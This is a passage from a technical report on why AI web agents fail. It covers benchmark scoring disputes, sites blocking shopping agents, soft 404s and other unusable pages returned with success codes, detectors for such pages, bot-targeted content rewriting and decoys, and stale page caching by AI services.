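Evaluators can also remove or change tasks for other reasons. The developers of Browser Use reported an 89% success rate after removing 55 tasks they considered impossible, though Akkil and colleagues say many of these were merely difficult. If all 55 had counted as failures, the rate would have been about 81%. Skyvern, another developer of web agents, removed 8 tasks and made many others easier. For example, it lowered the required rating for a chocolate chip cookie recipe from five stars to at least 4.5.

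In response, Akkil and colleagues wrote a revised benchmark of 535 tasks with explicit rules. Each task names the website the agent must use, so an answer from elsewhere counts as a failure. A person may clear a CAPTCHA on a site that is essential to the task. The evaluator may repeat a run that failed because of a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a temporary outage, but not one that failed because the agent made a mistake.

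Under these rules Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com. Blocks are unlikely to explain the drop from 87%, since the new rules are lenient about them. The revised benchmark has harder tasks, and agents can't switch to an easier website. OpenAI had also removed an unknown number of tasks before calculating its score. The researchers work for Emergence AI, the company behind Agent-E, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

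### Sites that refused shopping agents in autumn 2026

Access changes became a practical problem for customers in September 2026, when Meta launched Muse, an agent that can shop and book appointments. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Muse controls an up-to-date Chromium browser, and Meta told users that Muse's browsing would appear as their own activity. Amazon's robots.txt disallowed 99 other agents by name from the whole site, but it could not list Muse because Meta's documentation gives no user agent name for it.

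The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) reports that Amazon started blocking Muse on the night of 20 September, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Meta had not told it about Muse's visits, that the agent did not identify itself and that it appeared to store customers' login details. According to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. The failure was easy to recognise because shoppers saw pop-ups explaining that the agent violated Amazon's terms of use.

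Walmart had agreed to let Muse shop on its site, but several users still had trouble completing purchases, according to Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge. An agreement between companies evidently doesn't help customers until the bot defence can recognise the permitted agent. Chris Canal, who heads the AI safety evaluation company EquiStamp, told The Verge that agents set off defences designed to stop scammers and hackers.

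Other users reported that sites had worked with their agents and then stopped. UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*, also drawing on The Verge, names the car marketplace Cars.com and the US passenger railway Amtrak. The reports came from users of Muse, xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent called Instinct. They are weaker evidence of a block than a statement from the site's owner, and the accounts of individual companies vary in strength:

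| Company | Reported restriction | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse from its shop | Amazon confirmed it |
| JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab | Block agents from customers' accounts | Both companies confirmed it |
| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay for its data licence | Yelp confirmed it to TechCrunch |
| Walmart | Verification checks interrupt Muse | Walmart says this was not the purpose of the checks |
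| Zillow | Anti-scraping defences sometimes catch permitted agents | Zillow acknowledged it |
| Delta Air Lines | Does not let agents book flights | Delta says it has no integration for this, but has not confirmed blocking specific agents |
| Cars.com and Amtrak | Stopped working with some agents | Users' reports |
| Google | Blocks some accounts that use Muse | Users' reports on Reddit |

Coverage of Delta shows how a claim can become stronger as it passes from one outlet to another. Infobae writes that the airline prevents agents from booking tickets, while Engadget, citing TechCrunch, makes the narrower claim in the table. An agent might still be able to use an airline's ordinary website even if the airline has not built a connection for agents.

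The cause at Cars.com and Amtrak is uncertain. Either company may have deliberately introduced an access rule, or a supplier's default setting may have changed. A redesign or an extra login step could produce the same complaint. Cloudflare introduced its new recommended settings for agents only a few weeks before these reports, but nothing in the reports links the problems to those settings.

The agent may also have changed. Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, began testing browser agents in November 2025 and saw their behaviour change as developers updated the models. A task that failed in December might succeed months later, and a new model could fail in a different way. Finding out what happened at Amtrak would require records from before and after the failure, showing what the site sent and which version of the agent received it.

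## Pages that report success but lack the requested content

In October 2026 Zhang measured silent fetch failures, which Gundelach and colleagues had left out of their count of refusals. About a fifth of the pages returned with status 200 lacked the requested content. Search engines had faced part of this problem earlier.

### Soft 404s

A soft 404 is a response with status 200 to a request for a page that does not exist. Bar-Yossef, Broder and colleagues (2004) studied them in *Sic Transit Gloria Telae* to find out how many links on the web were dead. Many servers sent an error message, the site's homepage or an unrelated page, each with a success code, instead of a 404 error. The researchers followed the links on 544 randomly chosen live pages and found 1,244 dead ones, of which 205 (about 16%) were soft 404s. Zhang quotes a share of about 29% from the same study, which does not match these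 counts.

Their test for soft 404s sends the server a second request, for a page that almost certainly does not exist. The made-up address is in the same directory as the original but ends in 25 random letters. There are about 2.4 × 10³⁵ such sequences, so the chance of hitting a real page is negligible even in a directory with a million files. The test then compares the two responses:

1. If the made-up address produces an error, the server reports missing pages properly, so the original page counts as live.
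2. If the made-up address also produces a success code, but after a different number of redirects, the original page counts as live too.
3. If the number of redirects is the same and both requests end at the same address, or at nearly identical text, the original page is a soft 404.

Suppose the coffee shop stops selling the machine and redirects the old product page to its homepage. A request for a made-up product also ends at the homepage after one redirect. The test therefore marks the product page as gone, even though the homepage is a normal page.

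The made-up address has to be in the same directory because different servers may run different parts of a large site. In 2004, IBM's website returned a proper 404 for a missing page at the top level, but sent requests for a missing page in the US section to the US homepage.

The test never classifies a homepage as a soft 404, because a working homepage may redirect to the same place as a made-up address. It therefore misses parked domains, which are lapsed web addresses that someone else has registered and put to another use.

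Later researchers adapted the test. *An Evaluation of Link Neighborhood Lexical Signatures to Rediscover Missing Web Pages* (2011) used two altered addresses and required a similarity above 0.9 with both. One soft 404 in that study had a body of 37,210 bytes, so a large response does not prove that the page exists. *Quantifying Orphaned Annotations in Hypothes.is* (2015), a study of notes that readers had attached to web pages, extended the test to pages that required a login or denied access. It treated an address as a soft error if its content was at least 93% identical to a comparison page.

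A search engine can also find soft errors without looking at any page text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting Soft Errors by Redirection Classification*, scored each redirect from a log of 13.5 million. With equal weights, their formula is:

score = log₁₀ I + log₁₀ (N/M) − log₁₀ H

I is the number of redirects in the log that end at the same target. N is the number of addresses on the original site that redirect, M is the number of different targets they lead to, and H is the number of different sites those targets are on. If a shop redirects 1,000 discontinued products to one page on its own site, the score is 3 + 3 − 0 = 6. If a web directory redirects 1,000 addresses to 1,000 different sites, and nothing else in the log leads to those targets, the score is 0 + 0 − 3 = −3. With a cut-off of 3, the method found 73.6% of the soft errors in a sample of 1,000 redirects that the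 researchers inspected by hand, and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the legitimate redirects. An agent that requests a single page has no such log, so the method is better suited to companies that run search indexes than to agents.

Another approach is to train a program to recognise soft 404s. Prieto, Álvarez and Cacheda (2014) report in *Soft-404 Pages, A Crawling Problem* that their system found 98% of the soft 404s in a dataset they had built, and that 99% of the pages it flagged were soft 404s. These results may not carry over to the pages an agent requests.

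Google's *Farewell to soft 404s* (2008) discouraged site owners from using soft 404s. Google's current documentation also applies the term to empty pages and to pages that fail because a JavaScript file did not load. Google excludes such pages from Search.

Soft 404s, where a site returns a success status for a page that doesn't exist, are still common. Zhang requested made-up addresses on 1,507 sites, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned status 200. A language model classified those 172 responses by their content and labelled 28 of them ordinary pages. Most of the 28 really were homepages or listings, but they were the wrong response to the request. To detect this kind of error reliably, a check has to consider which page the tool requested as well as what came back.

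### Seven kinds of successful response

Soft 404s are only one way a successful response can lack the requested page. To measure all such failures, Zhang collected 7,293 pages that agents might need. Most of them, 4,795, were sources cited in ExpertQA, a dataset of AI-written answers whose claims specialists had checked. Others came from the Tranco popularity list, in three bands down to rank 1,000,000. Two smaller groups came from sites that cater to AI systems, either by publishing an llms.txt file, which lists useful pages for language models, or by offering their pages in Markdown, a simple text format.

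Zhang requested every page with both a static and a rendering client over three days. The collection respected robots.txt, but Zhang still requested pages when a site's robots.txt was unreachable. Neither client tried to get past a challenge. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then sorted the static responses with status 200 into seven types, using the requested and final addresses, the title, the first 3,000 characters of text and an extract from the rendered version.

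| Type | Example | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The requested article, product or listing | 3,575 |
| Block | A notice that the visitor's location is not supported | 83 |
| Challenge | A CAPTCHA or an automatic bot check | 159 |
| Shell | A product grid that shows only the word "Loading" | 354 |
| Error or substitute | The homepage in place of a deeper page | 341 |
| Parked | A hosting company's placeholder | 27 |
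| Consent wall | A privacy notice in place of the article | 21 |

These 4,560 responses include the 172 from made-up addresses. The types are based on what a reader could do with the text, not why the site sent it, so a block aimed at bots and one aimed at a whole country fall into the same type.

### How much of the page has to arrive

A response of the content type can still be incomplete if a script loads part of the page. To detect this, Zhang compared each static response with the rendered version of the same page and calculated its retention. Retention is the average of the share of the rendered page's sentences that appear in the static text and the same share for its numeric facts.

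Suppose the rendered page for the coffee machine has 40 sentences and 10 numeric facts. The static text contains 30 of the sentences (0.75) and 2 of the numeric facts (0.20), so retention is (0.75 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.475. Zhang counted a page as unusable if its retention was below 0.5, so this page would narrowly fail.

The cut-off is lenient for an agent that needs one particular fact. If the static text has all 40 sentences and every number except the price, retention is (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95, so the page counts as usable even for an agent that needs the price.

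Small losses of this kind are fairly common. Among 3,307 pages where both fetches returned content, the median retention was 0.985, but 17.3% of the pages lost more than a tenth of their sentences and numbers. Only 2.3% had retention below 0.5. Because large losses are rare, the choice of cut-off has little effect on the total share of unusable pages, which is 20.0% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 23.5% with 0.7.

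A static response therefore counted as unusable if its type was anything other than content, if its retention was below 0.5, or if it was returned for a made-up address. When the rendered fetch had also failed, there was nothing to compare the static response with, so it counted as usable if its type was content.

### How often it happens

The table shows what the static client received. The third column gives the share of all pages that returned status 200, and the fourth gives the share of those responses that were unusable. The last column covers refusals with an explicit code (401, 403 or 429).

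| Source of the pages | Pages | Status 200 | Unusable, of those | Explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links in llms.txt files | 595 | 90.6% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Sites that serve Markdown | 186 | 91.4% | 17.1% | 3.8% |
| Sites ranked 1 to 10,000 | 631 | 69.4% | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Sites ranked 10,001 to 100,000 | 622 | 66.1% | 20.9% | 18.6% |
| Sites ranked 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 464 | 71.1% | 16.4% | 14.7% |
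| Sources cited in ExpertQA | 4,795 | 52.1% | 23.2% | 25.7% |
| All pages | 7,293 | 60.2% | 20.9% | 21.5% |

The overall figure of 20.9% depends on this mix of pages and is not an estimate for the web as a whole, since more than half of the responses with status 200 came from the ExpertQA sources. The figure for llms.txt links is low partly because Zhang used only sites with links that had worked in an earlier check.

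The causes also differ between groups. On the ranked sites, shells and partly loaded pages were the largest problem. Challenges and block pages were concentrated among the cited sources, where they made up 8.2% of the responses with status 200. Two-thirds of these came from four hosts of documents and academic papers: Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer. An agent that reads scientific literature may therefore receive many more challenges and block pages with status 200 than one that compares hotels.

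The labels may overstate the share of unusable pages. Zhang had a second language model, Claude, review 300 items from the test set, which was a fifth of the data. The first model's labels implied that 25.5% of the pages in the test set were unusable, and the review lowered that estimate to 20.0% (95% confidence interval 13.3% to 27.7%). The first model had found nearly all the bad responses but had also rejected many good ones. If it made the same kind of error on the rest of the data, the overall share of unusable pages would be closer to 16% than 21%.

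Only one person, Zhang, checked the reviewed labels, and only for 60 items. Without seeing Claude's labels, Zhang agreed with Claude on whether the page was usable in 47 of the 57 cases that could be decided. The two then discussed the ten disagreements and settled them all in Claude's favour. Zhang said six had arisen from mistakenly judging the rendered page or the live site instead of the static text. The initial 47 of 57 is a better guide to reliability than the agreement after discussion, because Claude took part in that discussion. Agreement on the exact type was much weaker, so the total is more reliable than its breakdown into shells, challenges and other types.

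The requests also all came from one location during one week. Both clients identified themselves as ordinary desktop Chrome, and a site might respond differently to an agent that gives its real name. Zhang expects the same types of failure to appear elsewhere, but in different proportions.

### Detecting a bad response

An agent's tool usually has only the static response when it has to decide whether to trust a page. Zhang compared several checks that work with this information:

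- The text-length check flags any page with less visible text than a set minimum.
- The random-path comparison follows the idea of Bar-Yossef and colleagues. It measures how many three-word sequences the page shares with the site's response to a made-up address.
- The redirect check flags a request for a deeper page that ends at the homepage.
- The phrase check searches for wording typical of challenges and block pages.
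- The block detector comes from crawl4ai, an open-source program that collects web pages for language models.

Zhang also tested a combination of the first three, which flags a page if it has fewer than 930 characters, shares at least 30% of its three-word sequences with the response to a made-up address, or results from a redirect to the homepage. Three further detectors are models that classify pages by their text. The first is Qwen3-32B, a language model given instructions but no training for this task. The second is a conventional text classifier, which learns which words and letter sequences are typical of bad pages. The third is a small language model trained for the task.

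The table gives their results on 68 unusable pages and 195 good ones from the reviewed sample.

| Check | Unusable pages found | Good pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text length | 81% | 7% |
| Random-path comparison | 7% | 3% |
| Redirect to the homepage | 6% | 0% |
| Challenge and block phrases | 9% | 2% |
| crawl4ai block detector | 25% | 2% |
| Combination of the first three | 79% | 6% |
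| Untrained language model | 50% | 6% |
| Text classifier | 87% | 13% |
| Trained small language model | 82% | 13% |

Text length works well because shells, challenges and block pages tend to be short. On real addresses, the combination does no better than length alone, though it raises slightly fewer false alarms. It does better when the requested page doesn't exist. With 31 responses from made-up addresses added to the sample, the combination finds 86% of the unusable responses, compared with 76% for text length. The extra checks would therefore help an agent that sometimes follows outdated or mistyped links, while a length limit is mostly enough for one that revisits a few known pages.

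The random-path comparison can only help on a site that returns status 200 for missing pages, which explains its low score on real sites. That score also makes the comparison look less worthwhile than it is, since it needs only one extra request per site.

Suppose 1,000 pages arrive with status 200, and 200 of them are unusable. The combination detects 158 of the unusable pages (79%) and misses 42. Its unrounded false-alarm rate is 0.056, so it also flags about 45 of the 800 good pages. The agent treats the remaining 797 pages as sound, but 42 of them, about 5%, are unusable. Without the check, 20% of the pages it treats as sound would be unusable.

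With the text classifier, the agent would miss only 26 bad pages but wrongly flag about 106 good ones. Whether this is better depends on what the agent does with a flagged page. If it tries again with a real browser, the 61 additional false alarms take some extra time, but if it gives up on the page, the user loses 61 answers that were available. The false-alarm rates may be somewhat too high, because the reviewed sample contained more suspicious-looking pages than usual. Correcting for this lowers the combination's rate to 0.039 but raises the classifier's to 0.160.

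The combination missed 14 of the 99 unusable items (including made-up addresses). Nine of the 14 were shells with enough menu, licence or advertising text to exceed the length limit, such as a sports page whose scores load by script. Three more were substitute or error pages on sites without a made-up address to compare with. The text classifier's false alarms were mostly on ordinary articles and homepages with no visible defect, but it also flagged some short pages that were complete.

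The untrained language model did poorly for a different reason. It recognised 92% of the challenges but only a third of the shells, and classified most of the remaining shells as content. A shell has a plausible title, the right menu and no sign of a failure. This matters for agents that rely on the model alone to notice a bad page.

### Why a real browser is only a partial remedy

A tool could fill the shells by rendering every page, but in Zhang's measurements the median rendered fetch took 19.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the median static fetch. A tool can save time by starting with a static fetch and rendering only the pages that a detector flags.

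Zhang used the automatic labels to simulate several policies on 920 pages that returned status 200. "Missed" means the tool accepted an unusable static response without trying a browser.

| Policy | Content obtained | Missed | Pages rendered | Mean seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never render | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Always render | 80.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Render if the combination flags the page | 81.4% | 7.8% | 19.6% | 5.8 |
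| Render if the text classifier flags the page | 81.6% | 6.4% | 22.9% | 6.6 |
| Render if the trained language model flags the page | 81.8% | 6.2% | 23.6% | 6.7 |

The 0.0% for constant rendering is true by definition, because a tool that renders every page can't accept one without rendering it. Under that policy, 19.7% of the pages still had no usable content.

Rendering only the flagged pages took less than a third as long as rendering all of them. It also produced slightly more content, because a browser sometimes fails where a simple request succeeds. Of the pages whose static version was fine, 6.5% failed when rendered because the browser returned no text, received a block page or showed only a consent notice.

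Rendering recovered the main content for 75% of the shells but was less useful against refusals. The rendered client received status 200 for 43.5% of the pages that had openly refused the static client, but such a response may itself be a challenge or a shell. A tool that records only status codes would count all of these as repaired. Some rendered pages also looked complete but lacked content. Zhang opened 50 of the reviewed items in a normal desktop browser, and in 3 of the 47 cases that could be judged, the automated browser had missed content that a person could see.

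The tool therefore has to check the rendered result as well. With the combined detector, 81.4% of the pages yield content, 7.8% lack it but go undetected, and the tool renders the remaining 10.8% without success. The agent could report that 10.8% as failures if the tool indicates what happened. Zhang recommends that fetch tools label every response with an outcome, such as content, block, challenge or shell, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from the status code and the text.

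### How unusable pages distort citation checks

Researchers who study AI-written answers often check whether the cited sources still support the claims. If they treat every status 200 response as the real page, they will count some failed fetches as sources that don't support the claims. Zhang could measure the size of this error using ExpertQA because the dataset includes the passages that supported the claims in 2023.

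The test used 6,156 pairs of a claim and a cited source. For each pair, a language model judged whether the 2023 passage supported the claim, and then whether the most similar passage on the page fetched in 2026 did. If the 2026 page returned status 200 but no longer supported a claim that the 2023 passage had supported, the source had apparently drifted. This is called silent drift because no error code indicates the change.

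When every status 200 response counted as content, 274 of 1,254 pairs (21.9%) appeared to have drifted. But 217 of those 274 pages were unusable: 96 were error, substitute or parked pages, 73 were block pages or challenges, and 48 were shells or incomplete pages. After Zhang excluded all unusable responses, 57 of 981 pairs (5.8%) had drifted. The first method would suggest that more than a fifth of the sources no longer supported what people had cited them for, although most of those sources had not been read.

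The same numbers also show a weakness in the labels. Zhang's correction removed 273 pairs, of which 217 had counted as drift. In the other 56, the judging model found that the page labelled unusable still supported the claim. Some of these pages were probably incomplete but included the right passage, and others may have been good pages with the wrong label. The model can also make mistakes, and the two methods gave it different sets of pages, so bad fetches may not explain the whole difference between 21.9% and 5.8%.

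An evaluator without labels can still remove much of the error with the simple combined check, which reduced apparent drift to 10.2%.

The distortion can also reverse a comparison between AI systems. Two systems in ExpertQA took their sources from Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. One searched it before writing an answer and the other searched it afterwards. The system that searched first had slightly more drift when every status 200 counted as content (33.3% against 30.1%), but less when unusable pages were set aside (6.2% against 10.3%). Each corrected figure rests on at most 26 cases of drift, so they do not clearly show which system is better, but the original ranking had no sound basis.

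Counts of dead links, by contrast, are too low when they rely on status codes alone. Of the addresses cited in ExpertQA, 11.8% were dead by status code, but 16.0% no longer served the cited content once error pages, substitutes and parked domains were included. Much larger studies use only the status code. In the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), Sawood Alam re-examined 5.4 million addresses collected by the Pew Research Center and found about a quarter dead. He notes that he did not look for soft 404s, which might change the result.

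### Pages that a site rewrites for bots

In most of the cases so far, the wrong page was a by-product of a refusal, a script or a careless setting, but a site can also send bots different content on purpose. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes this practice, called cloaking, as serving different content depending on the visitor's identity.

Matt Butcher, the head of the software company Fermyon, explains one commercial version on the blog of Akamai, the content delivery network. Butcher (2025), in *Thwarting AI Bots with Edge Content Rewriting*, is concerned with competitors that copy a shop's prices in order to undercut them, and with AI companies that collect text for training. The system works in four steps:

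1. Akamai's bot detection gives each request a score for how likely it is to come from a bot.
2. Likely humans go to the normal site, and likely bots go to a rewriting program without being told.
3. The program loads the real page, finds a chosen element, such as the one that holds the price, and replaces its contents.
4. It sends the altered page to the bot and keeps a copy, which it gives to other bots for the next day or so.

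The replacement can be a fixed text or one written by a language model, such as a summary of a short story in place of the story. Butcher says his company has experimented with a small Llama model for this, but gives no figures on how many sites use the system or how well it works.

If the coffee shop used this mechanism, a shopping agent with a high bot score would receive the real product page with only the price element changed. If the replacement text says that the price is unavailable to automated visitors, the agent can report that. If the element is empty, the agent may look for a price elsewhere on the page and report the wrong one. The mechanism would also let a shop insert a false price, which an agent could not tell from a real one. Butcher speaks of redacting prices but does not propose falsifying them.

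Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth leaves the requested page's visible content unchanged and adds hidden links that lead to decoy pages, according to the company's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025). Site owners have to switch the feature on. The decoys waste crawlers' resources and help Cloudflare identify bots, since a person is unlikely to follow four links through pages of irrelevant text.

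An agent that fetches one product page and leaves would still get the real price. An agent that reads the page source and follows links to find more information is more likely to reach the decoy pages. Cloudflare says it bases the decoys on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, so an agent that read them would be more likely to give an irrelevant answer than a false one, although it might still attribute the text to the site's owner. The decoys also include instructions that keep them out of search engines, so an agent should not normally find them through a search.

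The checks that work well on shells and challenges are of little use against decoys and rewritten pages. These pages have as much text as normal ones, so they pass the length limit. They also involve no redirect to the homepage, contain no challenge wording and don't resemble the site's response to a made-up address. Comparing a static with a rendered fetch won't help if the site recognises both as bots and sends them the same altered text. If only the static client receives the altered version, one changed price barely lowers the retention. Under Zhang's labelling, a convincing decoy would probably have counted as content, so the 20.9% hardly covers this kind of substitution.

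Nobody has measured how often agents receive such pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of Reddit communities that argue about AI, searched 931,640 posts for mentions of anti-AI tools. It found 39 mentions of crawler tarpits, the group that includes AI Labyrinth and independent programs such as Nepenthes and Iocaine, and 953 of tools that alter images to protect them from training. But Reddit posts are a poor guide to what large shops and publishers install, and a site that deceives bots successfully has little reason to announce it. Someone can detect an altered price only if they already know the correct one, for instance from opening the page themselves.

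## How old copies of pages reach an answer

A genuine, complete page can still lead to a wrong answer if it is out of date. A tool may read a copy saved hours or years ago. Checks for short text or the wording of anti-bot challenges don't catch this, since an old product page looks just like a new one.

### Where a copy can sit

An agent can pick up old content in six places.

| Where the content is | Who decides how old it can get | What the model can learn about its age |
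|---|---|---|
| The site's delivery network | The site's owner | Nothing, unless the tool passes on the response headers |
| The AI service's own store | The AI company | Often nothing |
| A search index, or the snippet under a search result | The search company | A date, if the result includes one |
| A web archive | The archive | The date of the snapshot |
| The agent's store for the current task | The agent's developer | Whatever the developer's software shows |
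| The model's training | The AI company | At most a general cut-off date |

A content delivery network keeps copies of a site's pages close to visitors, so a tool can send a live request to the coffee shop and still receive the price from an hour ago. The shop can limit how long the network keeps a page, or delete the copy when a price changes, but it can't delete copies held by an AI company or a search index. An agent may also answer from a search snippet without opening the page.

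The best-known web archive is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Ishmam and Marino point out that it holds a finite set of snapshots, returns errors for pages it never saved and limits how fast visitors can request pages. *Modeling Updates of Scholarly Webpages Using Archived Data* (2020) notes that an archive can also miss changes between two snapshots. For example, it may hold the coffee machine's price from June and September but not from July.

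*WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that fetches pages for an agent and keeps them for the duration of one task, so that the model can search or reread them. When an action changes a page, the software saves the new version and keeps the earlier one as read-only. Its list of saved pages marks those still open in the browser as live, but gives no fetch times. Tasks in the experiments could last at most 60 minutes, so no copy made during a task could get older than that.

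A model can also repeat old page content from its training, though this is a copy only in a loose sense because the model does not store pages as files. It may have learned the coffee machine's price from an old page and repeat it without fetching a page.

Delays can also add up. If a content delivery network has held a copy of a page for an hour when an AI service fetches it, the service's fetch time makes the content look an hour newer than it is.

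### The rules for reusing a copy

The HTTP standard has rules for caches. A site's owner can send a header called Cache-Control with each page to set how a cache may reuse it:

- `max-age=3600`: a cache may reuse the page for 3,600 seconds, or one hour.
- `no-store`: a cache must not keep a copy.
- `no-cache`: despite its name, a cache may keep a copy, but has to check with the site before each reuse.
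- `private`: a visitor's own browser may keep the page, but a cache that serves many people may not.

If the owner sends no such instruction, a cache may choose a reasonable time itself.

Checking a cached copy with the site is called revalidation. The server sends each page with a version label (an ETag) or the date of its last change. Later, the cache sends the label or date back and asks for the page only if it has changed. If the page has not changed, the server replies with status 304 (Not Modified) and does not resend it. Otherwise, it sends the new version.

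Suppose the coffee shop sends `max-age=600` with its product page, and a cache fetches the page at 8:00. The cache may reuse its copy until 8:10. If a visitor requests the page at 8:11, the cache has to check with the shop's server, which returns either a short 304 response, meaning the page hasn't changed, or the page with the new price. A visitor can therefore see an old price for at most ten minutes after the price changes.

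In practice, many servers don't fully support this exchange. For *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) sent such requests to 53 servers that had supplied a label or a date. Only 11.3% replied with a 304, and most of the others sent the whole page again.

### What AI services do with these rules

Between 15 September and 10 November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how AI services reuse pages. They set up two websites with the same content, one behind Cloudflare with its caching switched off and one with no content delivery network, so any reuse had to come from the AI service.

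The test pages contained ordinary prose and unguessable codes. The researchers gave a service the address of a page and asked it to quote one of the codes, then asked for a different code from the same page. If the second answer was correct and the website's log showed no new request, the service had reused the page itself, not just its earlier answer. Each address carried a tag that identified the service, because xAI's fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser.

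In most of these tests, the researchers used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 and xAI's grok-4.3 through the companies' developer interfaces. They normally repeated each test at least three times. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite gave no usable answers about the test sites, so they used it only on public pages.

In every completed trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused a page fetched for one account to answer a question from another. An older Google model, gemini-2.5-flash, fetched the page again each time. Someone asking about the coffee machine for the first time can therefore get an old price because another user asked about it the day before.

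The consumer apps varied more. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's app reused one login's copy of the page for a second login in all three trials, and Grok did so in two of three. The Gemini app reused a copy only within the same login, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page every time.

Sharing might let one customer see a page meant for another. The researchers tested this with pages whose content depended on a personal code in the link, and found no leak. They did not test pages that depend on cookies.

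Chen and colleagues tested whether the services followed Cache-Control headers by publishing pages with 19 different settings and asking about each page again after 2.5 to 80 minutes. OpenAI reused every page for about 30 minutes before fetching it again, regardless of the setting. xAI never refetched a page during the test. Anthropic also ignored the settings until 15 October. From 17 October it refetched `no-store` pages for every question, but still reused pages marked `private` or `no-cache`. Anthropic warns in its documentation that its cache's behaviour may change.

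None of the three revalidated a copy. When they returned to a page, they requested all of it.

It is debatable whether these services are breaking the rules. Cache-Control governs copies of the page that the site sent, but an AI service may keep only the text it extracted, or separate passages from several sites. Chen and colleagues could not see what each service stores, and they consider it an open question how HTTP's limits should apply when an answer combines passages of different ages. Either way, the site owner's time limit doesn't control how old the information in an answer can be.

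### How far behind the answers were

Chen and colleagues also changed their test pages and measured how long the old version kept appearing. OpenAI began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI gave outdated ones for a day or more. Anthropic kept every copy of an HTML page for over three days. In the tests of OpenAI and xAI, frequent questions about a page did not make the service keep its copy longer.

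Since services might treat new, unknown websites differently, the researchers repeated the test on eight public counters. These are web addresses that return a single rising value, such as the number of the latest Ethereum block. The researchers asked each service for the current values every 45 minutes for about three days, and recorded the true values every five minutes. If a service answers at 14:00 with the value from 6:00, its answer is eight hours behind.

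| Service | Model | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Almost none |
| OpenAI | gpt-5-mini | About 1 hour |
| xAI | grok-4.3 | About 8 hours |
| Anthropic | claude-sonnet-5 | About 11 hours |

Anthropic's tool reports the age of the copy, and the researchers used that figure. The site's Cache-Control setting made no visible difference for any service.

These are medians, and some answers were much older. One counter belongs to NIST, the US standards institute, which publishes a new random number every minute and marks the page `no-store`. Anthropic usually answered from a copy of this page that it had fetched more than ten days earlier. OpenAI repeated the same value over many rounds for crates.io, a library of software packages, so some of its answers were about 40 hours old.

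Ordinary pages are harder to test because a service may quote the wrong passage for reasons unrelated to age. Chen and colleagues chose 90 homepages that change often and asked two questions about each at the same time, one using the normal address and the other using an address with a random tag, which made the services fetch the page again. They counted the answer for the normal address as stale if only the answer for the tagged address matched the current page. Cases where only the answer for the normal address matched can't be due to an old copy, so their frequency shows how often other errors occur.

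Anthropic's tool gave 20 stale answers and 3 of the reverse kind, which is clear evidence that it used old copies. Its reported fetch times confirm this, since 65% of its answers for the normal address used a copy fetched more than an hour earlier, and 7% used one more than a week old. The outdated Slack limits that Classmethod reported would fit this pattern. The results for the other services were inconclusive, with 12 stale answers against 4 of the reverse kind for xAI, 10 against 9 for OpenAI and 17 against 13 for Google.

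An answer can be out of date even when the site's log shows a fresh request. After OpenAI's tool had fetched the new version of a changed page, about 60% of its answers still quoted the old one. Those answers used about a third fewer input tokens and took less time, as if the model had not read a new page. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tool answers from the copy it already holds, and that the fetch only refreshes this copy for the next question. They call this a guess because they can't see inside the tool.

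If they are right, OpenAI's one-hour delay may partly reflect the test's own schedule. The test asked a question every 45 minutes, so an answer that used the copy fetched for the previous question would be at least 45 minutes old. An agent that checks a price once a day could get one that is a day old, unless another customer's question had refreshed the copy since.

Developers can avoid Anthropic's default delay in newer versions of its fetch tool by bypassing the cache with a setting called `use_cache`. The tests used an older version without this setting, but the researchers confirmed that a newer version could retrieve the current NIST page.

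### Errors that services remember

A service can also store a failure, which is called negative caching. DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, has long done this to avoid repeated lookups of names that don't exist.

In a test, Chen and colleagues returned an error (403, 404 or 503) during the first question. They then put a working page at the same address and asked again after various delays.

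Anthropic never requested the repaired page, whichever error the page had first returned, and kept answering that it was broken. The test ran for up to about 11 hours, so it doesn't show when Anthropic would have tried again. OpenAI sent no new request for about 25 minutes and then fetched the working page, but in 70% of those trials its answer still repeated the original error. xAI detected the repair promptly after a 403 or 503, but not after a 404.

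The effect is worst for brief faults, such as a 503 from an overloaded server, because a second attempt may succeed. OpenAI retried after a 503, but Anthropic sent one request and stopped. If the coffee shop's server was overloaded for one minute at 8:00, Anthropic's model could still report an error at 19:00. An agent that passes this on accurately reports what its tool returned, but its statement about the shop is out of date.

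Remembered refusals also affect site owners. If the shop blocks agents by mistake and corrects the setting an hour later, customers' assistants may keep reporting the refusal for the rest of the day. The shop's log won't show any failed visits during that time, because the assistants have stopped trying to load its pages.

A challenge page with status 200 could cause a longer-lasting problem, since a service may store it as though it were the requested page. For example, the software for *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web, saves the pages that agents cite so that evaluators can check the answers. A few sites blocked the automated browser, so people had to open those pages themselves, pass any human verification and replace the wrong copies. A service without such a review could use the challenge page for every customer until it discards the copy.

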